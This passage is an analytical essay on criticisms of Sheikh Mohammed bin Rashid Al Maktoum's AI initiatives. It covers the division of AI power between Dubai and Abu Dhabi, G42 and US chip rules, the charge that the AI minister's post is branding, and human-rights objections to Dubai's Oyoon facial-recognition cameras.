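# Criticisms of Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum's State-Led AI Ambitions

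## Who controls AI in the UAE: Dubai's programmes and Abu Dhabi's investments

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, known as emirates, on the Arabian side of the Persian Gulf. Each emirate has its own government and budget and keeps the income from its own oil. Abu Dhabi has more than nine-tenths of the country's oil, while Dubai has little oil left and depends on trade, tourism, property and finance. The federal government handles foreign policy, defence and federal law.

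Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum has been ruler of Dubai and vice-president and prime minister of the UAE since 2006. As prime minister, he chairs the federal cabinet. The president ranks above him. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the president from among themselves, and they have always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi, who since 2022 has been Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan.

Voters cannot remove either man. The rulers appoint half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council, the nearest thing to a parliament, and choose who may vote for the other half. The council can discuss bills and suggest changes, but it cannot block a law or dismiss a minister. Public criticism can lead to prison. A 2021 federal decree-law on rumours and cybercrime sets a minimum sentence of one year for spreading false news online and makes it a crime to post material that damages the reputation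 of the state or its leaders. In 2018 a court sentenced the human-rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison, partly over social-media posts. So nearly all published criticism of Sheikh Mohammed's AI programmes comes from foreign academics, journalists, politicians and rights groups, and the lack of criticism in the Emirati press is poor evidence that people in the country approve.

### Sheikh Mohammed's AI initiatives

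He has launched AI programmes from both offices. The Dubai ones bind the government of one emirate, while the federal ones bind ministries that serve all seven. The main ones are:

- October 2017, federal: a national AI strategy and a minister of state for AI.
- January 2018, Dubai: Oyoon, which links street and building cameras to a police centre that uses facial recognition.
- April 2019, federal: cabinet approval of the full AI strategy, with goals for 2031.
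- June 2023, Dubai: the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, to bring AI into city departments.
- April 2024, Dubai: the Dubai Universal Blueprint for AI, a yearly plan for adoption across government and business.
- May 2024, Dubai: One Million Prompters, a three-year scheme to train people to write instructions for AI systems.
- April 2025, federal: the Regulatory Intelligence Office, to track the effects of laws with AI and propose changes.
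- May 2025, federal: AI as a subject in all state schools, from kindergarten up.
- June 2025, federal: a plan to make an AI system an advisory member of the cabinet from 2026.
- April 2026, federal: a target of running half of government sectors, services and operations on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks of several steps themselves) within two years.
- June 2026, federal: approval of an AI and Data Authority.
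- September 2026, federal: the Cabinet AI Adviser, a set of 32 AI assistants for ministers.

His son Sheikh Hamdan, the crown prince, launched several of the Dubai schemes, but they fall under Sheikh Mohammed's authority as ruler.

The federal entries are harder to attribute to one man. Sheikh Mohammed announced the agentic AI project in April 2026 "under the directives" of the president. By September, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the president's brother, who is also a vice-president and deputy prime minister, was reviewing its progress. At a session of the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, officials told him that the first phase had surveyed government services and set priorities, TAG 91.1 reported in *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*. The second phase is to put agentic AI to use through a shared technical platform called FedAI. Emirati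 officials often use "under the directives" as a courtesy, so Sheikh Mansour's review is better evidence than the phrase that Abu Dhabi's ruling family helps run the project. Sheikh Mohammed is its public face and, as prime minister, is answerable for it.

### What each emirate has

Dubai's own programmes mostly aim to get people to use AI. The 2024 blueprint put a chief AI officer in each government body and set a goal of raising the economy's productivity by 50%. Dubai Future Accelerators, which started in 2016, pairs start-ups with public departments that want a problem solved. Neither programme requires Dubai to own a leading AI model or a very large data centre. Damac, a private property developer in Dubai, has committed at least $20 billion to data centres, but the money is for sites in the United States, according to Alexander (2026) in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race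 Despite War*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute.

Abu Dhabi has most of the hardware and the capital. Its best-known AI company is G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed founded in 2018 and still chairs. He is another of the president's brothers and the UAE's national security adviser. G42 develops language models, sells AI applications and invests in data centres. When the sums became too large for a private company, Alexander writes, G42 and Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, formed MGX, an investment company that aims for a $100 billion portfolio. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a CSIS study by researchers from Washington who visited the country in late 2024, lists MGX among the first four shareholders in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States. Abu Dhabi also has a graduate university for AI, opened in 2019, and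 a state research institute that makes the Falcon family of models.

The largest item is a campus of data centres. The UAE and US presidents attended its unveiling in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gave its planned power capacity as 5 gigawatts and said G42 was leading a group of American partners. G42 is building one gigawatt of this, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

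On the best public estimate, none of the Stargate UAE data centre is running yet. Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, told a conference in December 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, as The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported. In late October, after that quarter had ended, EconoTimes's *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* noted that G42 still gave no date more exact than "2026". *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centres, listed zero megawatts in operation on 23 November 2026. Epoch AI expected 200 in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. The zero is only an estimate, because Epoch AI's newest satellite picture of the site is a year old.

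All the data centres operating in the UAE in 2026 had a combined capacity of 476 megawatts, the highest in the Gulf, according to the Dubai daily Al Bayan (*الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*, 2026). The 5-gigawatt plan is more than ten times as large.

The plan may also change. Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states after the US and Israeli strikes of February 2026, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the authorities were revising the project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The first phase would go ahead with added protection, and the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42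 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the specifics.

Abu Dhabi has its own plan for AI in government, separate from both the federal target and Dubai's blueprint. In January 2025 the emirate set aside 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, to become an "AI-native" government by 2027, with every process automated and more than 200 AI tools in its departments. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that its crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2026, and that the emirate signed agreements on government services and education. The deals also included state investors and energy companies. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) adds that funds in the region were reportedly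 discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

### Does Dubai depend on Abu Dhabi?

Alexander is one of the few analysts to rank the emirates. He writes that Dubai and the smaller Gulf states have their own approaches to AI, but none is yet "as substantive and top-down" as those of Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. He says this in one sentence of a long paper and doesn't argue for it. The evidence has to come from who has the three things that large AI projects need: compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), capital, and American permission to buy the chips.

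Alexander reports that Khazna, a company owned by G42 and MGX, operates most of the UAE's data centres, so Abu Dhabi largely controls even the existing computing capacity. It also seems to control most of the capital. The UAE has promised Washington to match its own AI build-out with investment in American data centres, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cited that promise in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) when it loosened the chip rules. MGX is the body pledging tens of billions of dollars to such centres.

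Until July 2026, exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE required a US licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, keeps that requirement for most buyers but lifts it for UAE government agencies and companies on an approved list. The law firm Steptoe notes that the only Emirati companies on the list are G42, its cloud subsidiary, and Core42, another G42 business. No Dubai company is listed, so any that wanted these chips would have to apply for a licence or ask to join the list.

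The same rule also weakens the argument that Dubai depends on G42. Government agencies, including the federal ministries under Sheikh Mohammed's cabinet, can buy without a licence. The list also includes American companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. A Dubai department can therefore rent computing power from Microsoft or Oracle without going through G42. Renting also carries risks, as Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the Iranian strikes.

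Abu Dhabi's position is less secure than it looks, because the approval of G42 and Core42 runs only to 6 April 2027. By then they must either have become US companies or apply to keep the approval. Sheikh Tahnoon's programmes, like Sheikh Mohammed's, therefore depend on chips that the US government controls.

A more favourable reading is that the two emirates have split the work, with Abu Dhabi building the capacity and Dubai and the federal ministries finding uses for it. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. Ellison is promoting the project, but there are other signs of cooperation. The National (2025) reported that Dubai's crown prince attended the launch of Stargate UAE. In February 2026, G42 chose a summit in Dubai to unveil the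 chip it plans to use on the Abu Dhabi campus. Alexander also credits the federal government with moving early. It adopted its AI strategy and appointed an AI minister in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and some people at the time mocked the appointment as premature.

The split between Dubai and Abu Dhabi seems real, and it is unequal. Abu Dhabi could carry on without Dubai's training courses and accelerators, whereas a federal target of running half of government on AI agents needs a great deal of computing power, and Abu Dhabi owns most of the local supply. Dubai can still put AI to good use without owning the data centres. But Sheikh Mohammed cannot guarantee the national ambitions he announces, because they depend on decisions by the president's family and the US Commerce Department.

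### Objections to the Abu Dhabi side

Much of the sharpest foreign criticism of the UAE over AI is about G42. American officials worried for years that the company would pass US technology to China. It had held shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, and its data centres had used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms maker that is under US sanctions. A Wall Street Journal investigation, retold by The Jerusalem Post in July 2026, reported that the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted, and that he also ended up explaining to the Emiratis what Washington wanted changed.

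G42 says it has changed. It told the CSIS researchers that it sold its Chinese holdings in November 2023 and scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one of its representatives admitted that much of the equipment had already lost considerable value. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, said its staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed. When critics attacked the July 2026 chip rule, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate. The company's position, in Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, was that the change would make AI more secure.

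The CSIS researchers, whose visit the UAE embassy in Washington had helped to arrange, were not fully persuaded. They cited a Bloomberg report that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. They also found it odd that China had not publicly complained about the removal of the Huawei equipment, given how it has retaliated against other countries. The removal has an outside witness, though that witness has invested in the company. The sale of the shares is weaker evidence of a break with China if the shares went to another fund Sheikh Tahnoon oversees.

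A second objection is about how much one person controls. Sheikh Tahnoon is the national security adviser, chairs G42, heads MGX and oversees sovereign wealth that CSIS puts at a reported $1.5 trillion. CSIS also says that after a scandal in 2019, G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, a state-controlled company tied to the hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists. Alexander partly defends such centralisation. He grants that reliance on a few royals can waste capital and bring sudden reversals, but he thinks it has let Gulf states move on AI faster than most countries. Speed is a fair answer to concerns about competence, but it doesn't address concerns about surveillance, and the UAE has no legislature that could investigate them.

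Another criticism concerns money that reached President Trump's family. In *American National Security FOR SALE*, Senate Banking Committee Democrats describe how, four days before the January 2025 inauguration, an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. They list ten later US decisions that helped the UAE, including permission in November 2025 for G42 to buy 35,000 Nvidia chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, made the same complaint about the July 2026 rule. The minority-party document relies largely on press reports and claims only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The Commerce Department instead attributed the rule to the military partnership and Emirati support during the strikes on Iran. The order of events justifies an inquiry,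 but it does not show that the purchase led to the chip approval.

Very little of this can fairly be held against Sheikh Mohammed. He does not run G42 or MGX, and the Senate Democrats name Sheikh Tahnoon as the buyer of the World Liberty stake. But CSIS urged American policymakers to ask what the Emirati government, which Sheikh Mohammed leads as prime minister, is doing to separate companies other than G42 from Chinese AI technology. Its main example was e&, the state-owned telecoms company, which signed an agreement with Huawei covering data centres in February 2024 and a $1 billion cloud deal with Amazon that October. Four months after the Huawei agreement, Omar Al Olama, the AI minister in Sheikh Mohammed's cabinet, said he expected "complete alignment" with the United States on AI, an assurance the prime minister can reasonably be asked to back up.

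Critics often miss the distinction between the emirates. In a 2025 essay on Sheikh Mohammed's plan to use AI in lawmaking, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders attributed to the UAE a $3 billion plan to become an "AI-native" government. The sum, slogan and date match the programme that Abu Dhabi announced in January 2025. That programme covers Abu Dhabi's own departments, and Sheikh Mohammed neither launched nor funds it. The mistake is easy to make because the campus in Abu Dhabi is called Stargate UAE and the US Commerce Department describes G42 as the UAE's "national AI champion". It doesn't affect most of their essay, because the main subject, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, belongs to the cabinet that Sheikh Mohammed chairs.

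## The AI minister and the charge of branding

Sheikh Mohammed announced the UAE's national AI strategy in October 2017. Days later he reshuffled the federal cabinet and made Omar Al Olama minister of state for artificial intelligence, with the job of making the UAE the "most prepared country" for the technology, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. Al Olama, then 27, had worked on future planning in the Prime Minister's Office and managed the World Government Summit, a yearly conference in Dubai where the government presents its plans to foreign leaders and executives.

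Al Olama had an office, though some newspapers wrote of a new ministry. In *How the UAE's New Minister of AI Views the Future Of Tech* (Johnson, 2018), he described his duties as developing and attracting talent, spreading AI through government and joining the international debate about its risks. The National's *UAE Cabinet forms Artificial Intelligence Council* reported that in 2018 he also became chairman of a ten-member council, with people from every emirate, to work out where government and schools could use AI.

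The *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, the full plan that the cabinet approved in 2019, assigned the AI Office to broker partnerships and help other ministries. The office ran courses and paid for some pilots, including research on software to detect tuberculosis in X-rays. These are a coordinator's tasks, and they depend on other ministries wanting the help. The government does not seem to have published the office's first budget or the size of its staff, so outsiders cannot tell what resources came with the minister's title.

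### The sceptics' argument

The charge of branding rests on three claims. A government can create a title or announce a "world first" at almost no cost. The announcement brings in press coverage and investors whether or not anything follows. And in a country without an elected parliament or a free press, nobody with any power later checks whether the government followed through.

The government's own documents give some support to the first two steps. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) called the strategy the first of its kind in the world. Canada had announced a national AI strategy that March, and China had published one in July, so the Emirati claim is true only if it means the first strategy aimed at improving government performance. The claim that Al Olama was the world's first AI minister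 is sounder, since no other country seems to have had one before him. But the trade site 4Hoteliers credited Dubai's tourism-marketing corporation as the source of its January 2018 report on the appointment, *UAE appoints world's first Minister for Artificial Intelligence*.

The 2031 strategy has eight objectives, and the first is to "build a reputation as an AI destination". This objective includes a brand called UAI and a seal of approval for AI companies. The government added that it relied heavily on achieving the other seven, which is a reasonable answer to the charge of branding. A small country competing with London and Shenzhen for engineers also has good reason to advertise. The strategy praised Singapore's "Smart Nation" campaign for backing its brand with regular, substantive indicators of progress, and the UAE can fairly be held to the same standard.

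Few named people have argued in full that the AI minister's appointment was branding. The closest example from 2017 is The New Arab's *Three more ministries added to UAE's mammoth government*, a wry news report that placed the AI post alongside the cabinet's "unorthodox" portfolios for happiness and tolerance. The unnamed experts it cited talked about prestige, but in relation to the UAE's Mars mission. The New Arab is Qatari-owned, and the UAE was blockading Qatar at the time.

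Two later critics come closer to making the charge of branding. Liloia's *How the UAE Is Betting Big on AI* (2025) argues that the country uses AI to gain soft power and strengthen its brand as a modern state. Al Khatib's *Beyond Techwashing* (2024), an essay for the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argues that Emirati talk of "openness" in AI is often marketing. Both draw mainly on Abu Dhabi's models and investments. Al Khatib also mistakenly calls Sheikh Mohammed the AI minister and credits him with the strategy's foreword, which Al Olama wrote.

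Liloia and Al Khatib both think the programmes have substance. Liloia worries that foreign governments will come to depend on Emirati AI and so go easier on the country's human-rights record. Al Khatib sees AI policy as part of the state's security apparatus. If they are right, the UAE's AI plans are a problem because they are working, which is nearly the opposite of the charge that they are only for show.

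The strongest evidence for the third step comes from Human Rights Watch (2021), writing about Expo 2020, the world's fair that Dubai held from October 2021 to March 2022. It argued that the UAE uses expensive showcase events to look open and tolerant while it jails critics and keeps out researchers. The government's 2017 Soft Power Strategy documents this motive, since it set the goal of establishing the country's reputation as modern and tolerant. Human Rights Watch did not discuss AI, so applying its argument to AI announcements is an inference, though the reputation goal in the AI strategy makes it a fairly easy one.

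Human Rights Watch also spoke to five journalists from four international news organisations with offices in Dubai. They said that at three of the four, the office limited coverage critical of the UAE. The sample is small and anonymous, and the examples were political, such as the attempt by Sheikh Mohammed's daughter Latifa to flee the country. Delays to a technology project such as flying taxis are presumably safer to write about. But the journalists also said that they often had to guess where the limits were, and that kind of uncertainty tends to make people cautious.

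Al Olama defended his post by telling Al-Monitor (2019) that the UAE did not need to "wait and be followers in the AI revolution".

### What happened to earlier targets

If the sceptics are right, old promises have probably lapsed without the government mentioning them. Nearly all the targets below are Dubai's, and most are outside the AI minister's remit, but they come from the same ruler and reflect his habit of announcing a figure and a deadline.

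Dubai says it met the best known of these targets. In 2018 it set a deadline of 12 December 2021 for removing paper from its government. In October 2021 it reported completing 98% of the strategy's objectives, and in December, according to the Dubai Media Office, Crown Prince Sheikh Hamdan declared Dubai's government the world's first to go paperless. The strategy covered paper in customer transactions and between government employees, which is narrower than the word "paperless" suggests, and the government measured its own results. Even so, this was a large change with a fixed deadline, and officials reported their progress along the way.

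It is harder to tell whether Dubai met its blockchain target. In 2016 it promised to move all applicable government transactions onto blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter, by 2020. Several departments, including the land registry, built services on it. Dubai does not seem to have published a final count of how many transactions moved, and because the promise covered only "applicable" transactions, officials could call almost any number a success.

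Two other dates passed without the promised result. The National ran a headline about the UAE phasing out immigration officers in favour of AI by 2020. Officers still staff passport desks at Dubai's main airport, although many travellers now use automatic gates. The headline may have overstated the plan. The missed date for flying taxis is clearer. In February 2017 the head of Dubai's transport authority said that a Chinese passenger drone would begin regular flights that July, but it did not. Dubai tested a German aircraft without passengers that September, and in 2024 it signed an agreement with the American maker Joby Aviation that planned commercial flights for 2026, nine years after the first date.

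The target for driverless transport is not due until 2030, and whether Dubai meets it will depend on what is counted. Al Khatib gives the target as a quarter of *mass transit*, whereas Dubai's official wording is a quarter of all transport. Dubai has already met Al Khatib's version, since its metro has run without drivers since opening in 2009 and carried more than a third of the emirate's public-transport passengers in 2024. Most of the work remains on the official version, which also counts private cars. Dubai's police also set a target for robots to make up a quarter of patrolling officers by 2030, according to Gulf Business.

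Al Olama's foreword to the federal AI strategy offers a weaker kind of number, up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra growth. This is a theoretical ceiling, since it assumes that every industry automates as much as it possibly can, which would raise the country's economic output by 26%. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) nevertheless describes it as an economic target. Nobody can hold a minister to a number like that. The plan to train a third of each year's science and engineering graduates in AI, about 2,000 students, would be a much better test, provided the government publishes the totals.

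The record partly supports the sceptics. Dubai can meet a deadline, but of the four targets whose dates have passed, it seems to have reported a final result for only one, which it says it met.

### How many people use AI

The best evidence against the charge is that AI use is widespread in the UAE. Microsoft estimated that 59.4% of the working-age population used generative AI in the first half of 2025 and 64.0% in the second half, the highest share of any country in both periods. It bases these estimates on anonymised data about the use of its own products, adjusted for factors such as internet access and the mix of devices in each country.

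The estimate did not come from the Emirati government, but Microsoft also has an interest in the result, because it has invested in G42 and sells AI services in the UAE. Its method may also fit the UAE less well than most places, because a large part of the workforce is low-paid migrants who may rarely use a computer. These are reasons to doubt the exact percentage, but they could hardly make a country with little AI use rank first in the world.

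Other assessments agree. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council in Washington, credits state coordination, long-term planning and sovereign capital with speeding up the development and adoption of AI in the UAE. In past years, the Atlantic Council has listed the UAE embassy among its largest donors. *In an AI-Driven World, Al Olama Makes the Case for Cognitive Breadth*, a profile of the minister in the business magazine MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, treats his appointment as an early bet that is now producing measurable results.

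It is unclear how much of this is Al Olama's doing. The UAE is rich and well connected, and most of its residents are foreigners of working age. Singapore, which has similar advantages, came second in Microsoft's ranking. High use shows that the ambition was realistic and that the government at least did not hinder it, but it does not show that a minister's title made the difference.

The government's own figures should be considered separately from these. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year through 1,633 services, with 92% customer satisfaction. Sheikh Mohammed's ministers reviewed that year at a cabinet meeting in September 2026. The satisfaction figure covers only "priority services", and a digital transaction need not involve AI. Paying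 a fine on a website counts, for example. The totals are good evidence that Emiratis and foreign residents deal with the state online, which was already the aim of the e-government programme that preceded the AI strategy.

### The merger of June 2026

Al Olama's post has also grown considerably since 2017. He took on the digital economy and remote work in 2020 and became director general of the Prime Minister's Office in 2023, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. He is also vice-chair of the World Government Summit, so promotion has remained part of his work.

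On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed approved the AI and Data Authority and made Al Olama its chairman. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* lists the three bodies whose functions the authority takes over: Al Olama's own AI office, the digital-government arm of the telecoms regulator, and the UAE Data Office. The authority will lead the national AI strategy, run government data platforms, set standards for data and AI, and check that federal bodies comply. It reports directly to the cabinet.

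This is much more than a title. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises companies in Dubai, wrote that the merger was "not a cosmetic restructuring", because it dealt with real confusion over who regulated what. But Al Tamimi & Company, another law firm, says the authority's practical importance depends on whether it gets powers to make and enforce rules. Al Olama is also not at the top of the federal AI structure. Sheikh Mansour chairs the ministerial council for AI, and Sheikh Mohammed confirmed him in that post when he renamed the council in April 2026.

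The merger also invites a new objection, that the combined body's duties can conflict. It has to increase the digital economy's share of GDP, spread AI through the government and take care of the data office's work. The first two jobs go faster when data moves freely between departments, but a data office sometimes has to stop it from moving. The authority will also set the standards for data platforms it runs itself, and its chairman runs the office of the prime minister, who wants the platforms built.

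No named critic seems to have made the objection in quite this form, so it is best treated as an inference. Morgan Lewis comes closest when it asks whether AI and digital government will "crowd out" data-protection enforcement in the authority's early phase, though the firm worries more about attention and staff than about a conflict of interest. It is optimistic overall and does not think that regulation and commercial growth have to compete.

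A good reply to the objection is that the merger did not remove a working watchdog. The Data Office existed on paper but, as Morgan Lewis notes, never became fully operational. A busy regulator with mixed motives may well protect people better than one that never fully operated. But the federal government could have copied Dubai's international financial centre, a free zone with its own laws, where a separate data-protection commissioner issues decisions and imposes sanctions.

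## Dubai's police cameras and the human-rights objections

Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes", is the AI programme most clearly tied to Sheikh Mohammed. Dubai Police run it and answer to him as the emirate's ruler, and he has publicised it himself.

Abu Dhabi has a separate system called Falcon Eye, which Sheikh Mohammed does not control. *UAE AI Surveillance Model Moves from Cameras to Command Intelligence* (2026), an article from the security trade fair Milipol, reports that Falcon Eye's network has more than 45,000 sensors, including number-plate readers and cameras with facial recognition. The federal Interior Ministry, part of the cabinet that Sheikh Mohammed chairs, has access to all police cameras, according to a 2023 New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald. The State Security Agency, also a federal body, sits on the committee that oversees Oyoon.

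### How Oyoon works

Dubai Police launched the Oyoon camera network in January 2018, largely by connecting cameras that other government agencies already had. By March 2019 these were sending live video to a central command centre, an officer told a conference covered by Gulf News (2019). They included 5,000 cameras on the metro and thousands more on roads and at tourist sites. Malls and hotel chains joined as partners, and the police have required businesses to send video from their security systems to a central database.

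Software then turns each face in the video into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match among photographs processed in the same way. In 2017 the police described a database of known or wanted criminals, according to Biometric Update's *Dubai Police turn to AI and biometrics for crime prevention*. By 2023 the system also drew on photographs from airport customs and residents' identity cards, according to the Deccan Herald report. Nearly everyone who lives in Dubai or has flown in is therefore in the collection, whether or not the police suspect them of anything.

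Officers can also upload a suspect's photograph, and the system looks for that face across the city. It finds wanted cars by their number plates.

In the 2017 design, a match with the wanted list automatically alerted officers on patrol. Staff at the command centre can follow the person on live video and see where every emergency vehicle is. The centre's acting director said in 2023 that if someone committed a crime, "within a minute I will know which direction" they had gone. The police do not seem to have published how close a match must be, whether a person has to check it before an arrest, or how long they keep records of people who have done nothing wrong.

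Other software makes predictions. One program forecasts where thieves will strike next, and officials said it was right 68% of the time, twice as often as an older model. Another used nationality, among other factors, to pick out the roughly 4,000 most dangerous drivers in Dubai, who were to receive text messages telling them to take care. Sheikh Mohammed has also been shown plans for Area 56, a 300-million-dirham (about $82 million) centre for predictive policing, according to Dubai Protocol. In November, *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (Ali, 2026) described the newest addition, a self-driving patrol robot that recognises faces and number plates.

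Dubai bought some of its facial-recognition systems from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Huawei, and the police force's head of AI, Major General Khalid Alrazooqi, said the Chinese "are the best" in the field. American worries about Chinese technology in the UAE usually centre on G42, but they also apply to Sheikh Mohammed's police.

### The number of cameras

Rights groups usually say that Dubai has more than 300,000 cameras, a figure that comes from Sheikh Mohammed himself. He tweeted it on 14 July 2021 after visiting police headquarters, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid briefed about ‘Oyoon’ security surveillance programme in Dubai*, and Reynolds (2021) quoted the same number from him in The National. The government's press release on the visit, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid visits Dubai Police headquarters*, did not include the number of cameras.

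He did not say that all 300,000 cameras could recognise faces. According to the Deccan Herald report, "at least 10,000" could identify a passer-by in 2023. Americans for Democracy and Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB), a Washington campaign group, claims in *The Rise of AI Surveillance in the UAE* that all 300,000 have facial recognition, which goes further than the evidence. The gap may matter less than it seems, since software can also search recorded video from ordinary cameras.

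The figure of 300,000 is believable as a total for every camera in the emirate. Neighbouring Sharjah, which has far fewer people, had 172,544 cameras in April 2026 (Ali, 2026, *172,544 surveillance cameras help make Sharjah safer*). But the Dubai figure is more than five years old.

### What the police say it has achieved

Oyoon's facial recognition helped the police arrest 319 suspects in 2018, its best-known result. The police did not say how many innocent people the software had flagged, or how many of the 319 they would have caught without it. Milipol was still citing the 2018 total in September 2026, so the police have probably not published a newer one.

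Dubai Police also say they cut their emergency response time from 6.46 minutes to less than three. The credit goes to software that decides where patrols should wait, which doesn't need to recognise faces. In 2025 the force scored 99.9% for how safe people feel in the daytime, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Police redefine public safety with a score of 99.9%*. A federal statistics centre ran that survey with the Interior Ministry. Dubai is clearly safe, but it was known for low crime before Oyoon, and none of these figures isolates the effect of the cameras.

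### What the human-rights groups say

Human Rights Watch makes the most detailed case against the cameras in *UAE* (2023), published on 30 November, the day the COP28 climate summit opened in Dubai. The group warned delegates that the network could identify any visitor from data taken at customs and track them around the city, and said that facial recognition in public spaces violates international human-rights standards. The report gives strong evidence that the state punishes critics, but all of it concerns online posts and private communications, and the report does not describe anyone the police found through a street camera.

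ADHRB made a similar case in April 2025. It argued that people who know they are being watched change their behaviour, and it called for transparent laws and accountability for misuse. Its argument relies heavily on Human Rights Watch's points and adds little evidence.

The Brussels-based European Centre for Democracy and Human Rights (ECDHR) focuses on errors and redress. In its undated *The Gulf’s Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, it says that nobody independent audits the UAE's police AI and that people have no procedure for challenging its mistakes. It also fears that predictive software will flag migrant workers because of who they are. ECDHR gives no example of such software, but the dangerous-driver program is a mild one. The group is less careful about arrests, saying that Oyoon led to hundreds of them for "suspicious" activities. The police said only that facial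 recognition had helped them catch 319 suspects.

Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* argues that Gulf governments publish ethical rules for AI and then exempt security uses from them. It adds that facial recognition makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women, a concern in the UAE, where 88% of residents are migrants. This is a fair reason to test Dubai's Oyoon camera system, but the error rates come from other software, and no outsider seems to have tested Oyoon.

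Two of the groups that critics often cite make no case against the cameras in their main recent reports. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025*, its latest annual entry, covers mass trials, disappearances and the eviction of low-paid workers, but does not mention facial recognition or AI. FairSquare's *extraction and autocracy in the UAE*, a September 2023 briefing for people going to COP28, calls the country a "deeply repressive surveillance state", but its surveillance section is about spyware and a messaging app.

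### Arrests during the 2026 war

When Iran began attacking the UAE, the authorities banned people from filming the strikes or sharing footage of them. Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026) counted at least 375 arrests in the UAE between 3 March and 8 April. That seems to be Abu Dhabi's total, since AFP's *Abu Dhabi police arrest more than 350 over footage, disinformation* (2026) quotes the same number from that emirate's police. Dubai's police also made arrests, and a group representing some of the detainees said at least 35 British citizens were in custody there, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE arrests dozens of British citizens over online posts during Iran war* (2026).

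One Dubai case suggests that the police monitor private messages. An airline employee shared an image of smoke rising above a building with colleagues in a closed WhatsApp group. According to *Airline worker arrested by Dubai police after sharing photos of bomb damage* (Clarke, 2026), the police report said that officers learned of the image "through electronic monitoring operations". The campaign group Detained in Dubai took this as confirmation that the police can detect private WhatsApp messages, but the Free Press Journal noted that another member of the group might have leaked it.

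The Emirati embassy in London said that such material "can incite public panic" and give a false picture of the country. Al Shouk's *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister* (2026) reports that Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, told a Dubai summit in September that the government had treated fake news as a security threat during the war. ADHRB's *Filming Conflict and the Boundaries of Expression* (2026) notes that officials also worried about exposing sensitive sites. This is a serious reason to stop people broadcasting where missiles land, but a poor one for prosecuting a flight attendant who, according to ADHRB's *In the UAE, a Private Message Can Cost You Everything* (2026), sent a photo of a drone to a private chat and asked if it was safe to walk through the airport.

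None of these accounts describes Oyoon leading the police to anyone. Officers reportedly went door to door and stopped people in the street to look through their phones. The arrests are good evidence of how harshly the state treats speech, but they don't show what the cameras are for.

### Does the argument against Oyoon hold?

Put together, the groups' objections form one argument:

1. Oyoon can identify anyone in public.
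2. The law punishes peaceful criticism.
3. No independent court or regulator limits how the police use the system.
4. Oyoon therefore deters dissent, even if the police use it only against criminals.

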